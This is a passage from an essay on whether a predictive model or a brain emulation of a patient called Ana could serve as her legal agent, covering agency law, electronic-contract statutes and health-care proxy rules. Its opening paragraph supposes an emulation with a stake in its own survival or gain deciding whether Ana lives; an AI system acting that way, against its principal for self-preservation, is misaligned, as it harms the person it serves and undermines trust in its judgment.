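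The emulation's own interests may conflict with Ana's. If the laboratory plans to delete the emulation when Ana dies, the emulation has a reason to keep her alive. If it would then inherit her savings or be recognised as the only Ana, it has a reason to let her die. Human surrogates can have similar conflicts, but the emulation's perfect similarity to Ana makes the problem worse, because if she cared about her own survival, a faithful copy will probably care about its own. The laboratory could reduce the conflict by guaranteeing that the emulation's future won't depend on its answer.

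### What the law of agency requires

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American common law, defines agency by two conditions. The principal and the agent must both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf, and the agent must be subject to the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent has to put the principal's interests first. The agent doesn't have to resemble the principal, so a stranger who meets both conditions can bind Ana. A perfect copy of her would have to meet them too.

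The *Restatement*'s commentary says that a computer program can't be an agent in this sense and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, but its output can still have legal effects. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) protects such contracts if the system's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If Ana had set her model to answer the employer, its email on Wednesday could have bound her, much as any automatic reply might. But if engineers had connected it to her email account without permission, the employer would have had little basis for treating the acceptance as hers, even if she would have sent the same message.

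An unconscious patient can't instruct or dismiss an agent, and under the *Restatement* an agent's authority normally ends when the principal permanently loses capacity, unless a written document such as a durable power of attorney provides otherwise. But the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a model law for US states, defines a health-care agent as an individual, and England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who holds such a power over a person's welfare to be an adult individual. Neither act would currently allow a P4 or an emulation to fill the role. The English act does require decision-makers to consider the patient's past wishes and values, so a model's output might be admitted as evidence of them.

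A legislature could change the law to recognise emulations as persons. Ana could then appoint hers, but the emulation would have to agree. A P4 has no preference about taking the job, whereas an emulation might refuse to decide whether Ana lives or dies. If Ana was scanned after signing the appointment, the emulation would remember signing it, but only as the principal, so someone would still have to ask whether it was willing to be the agent.
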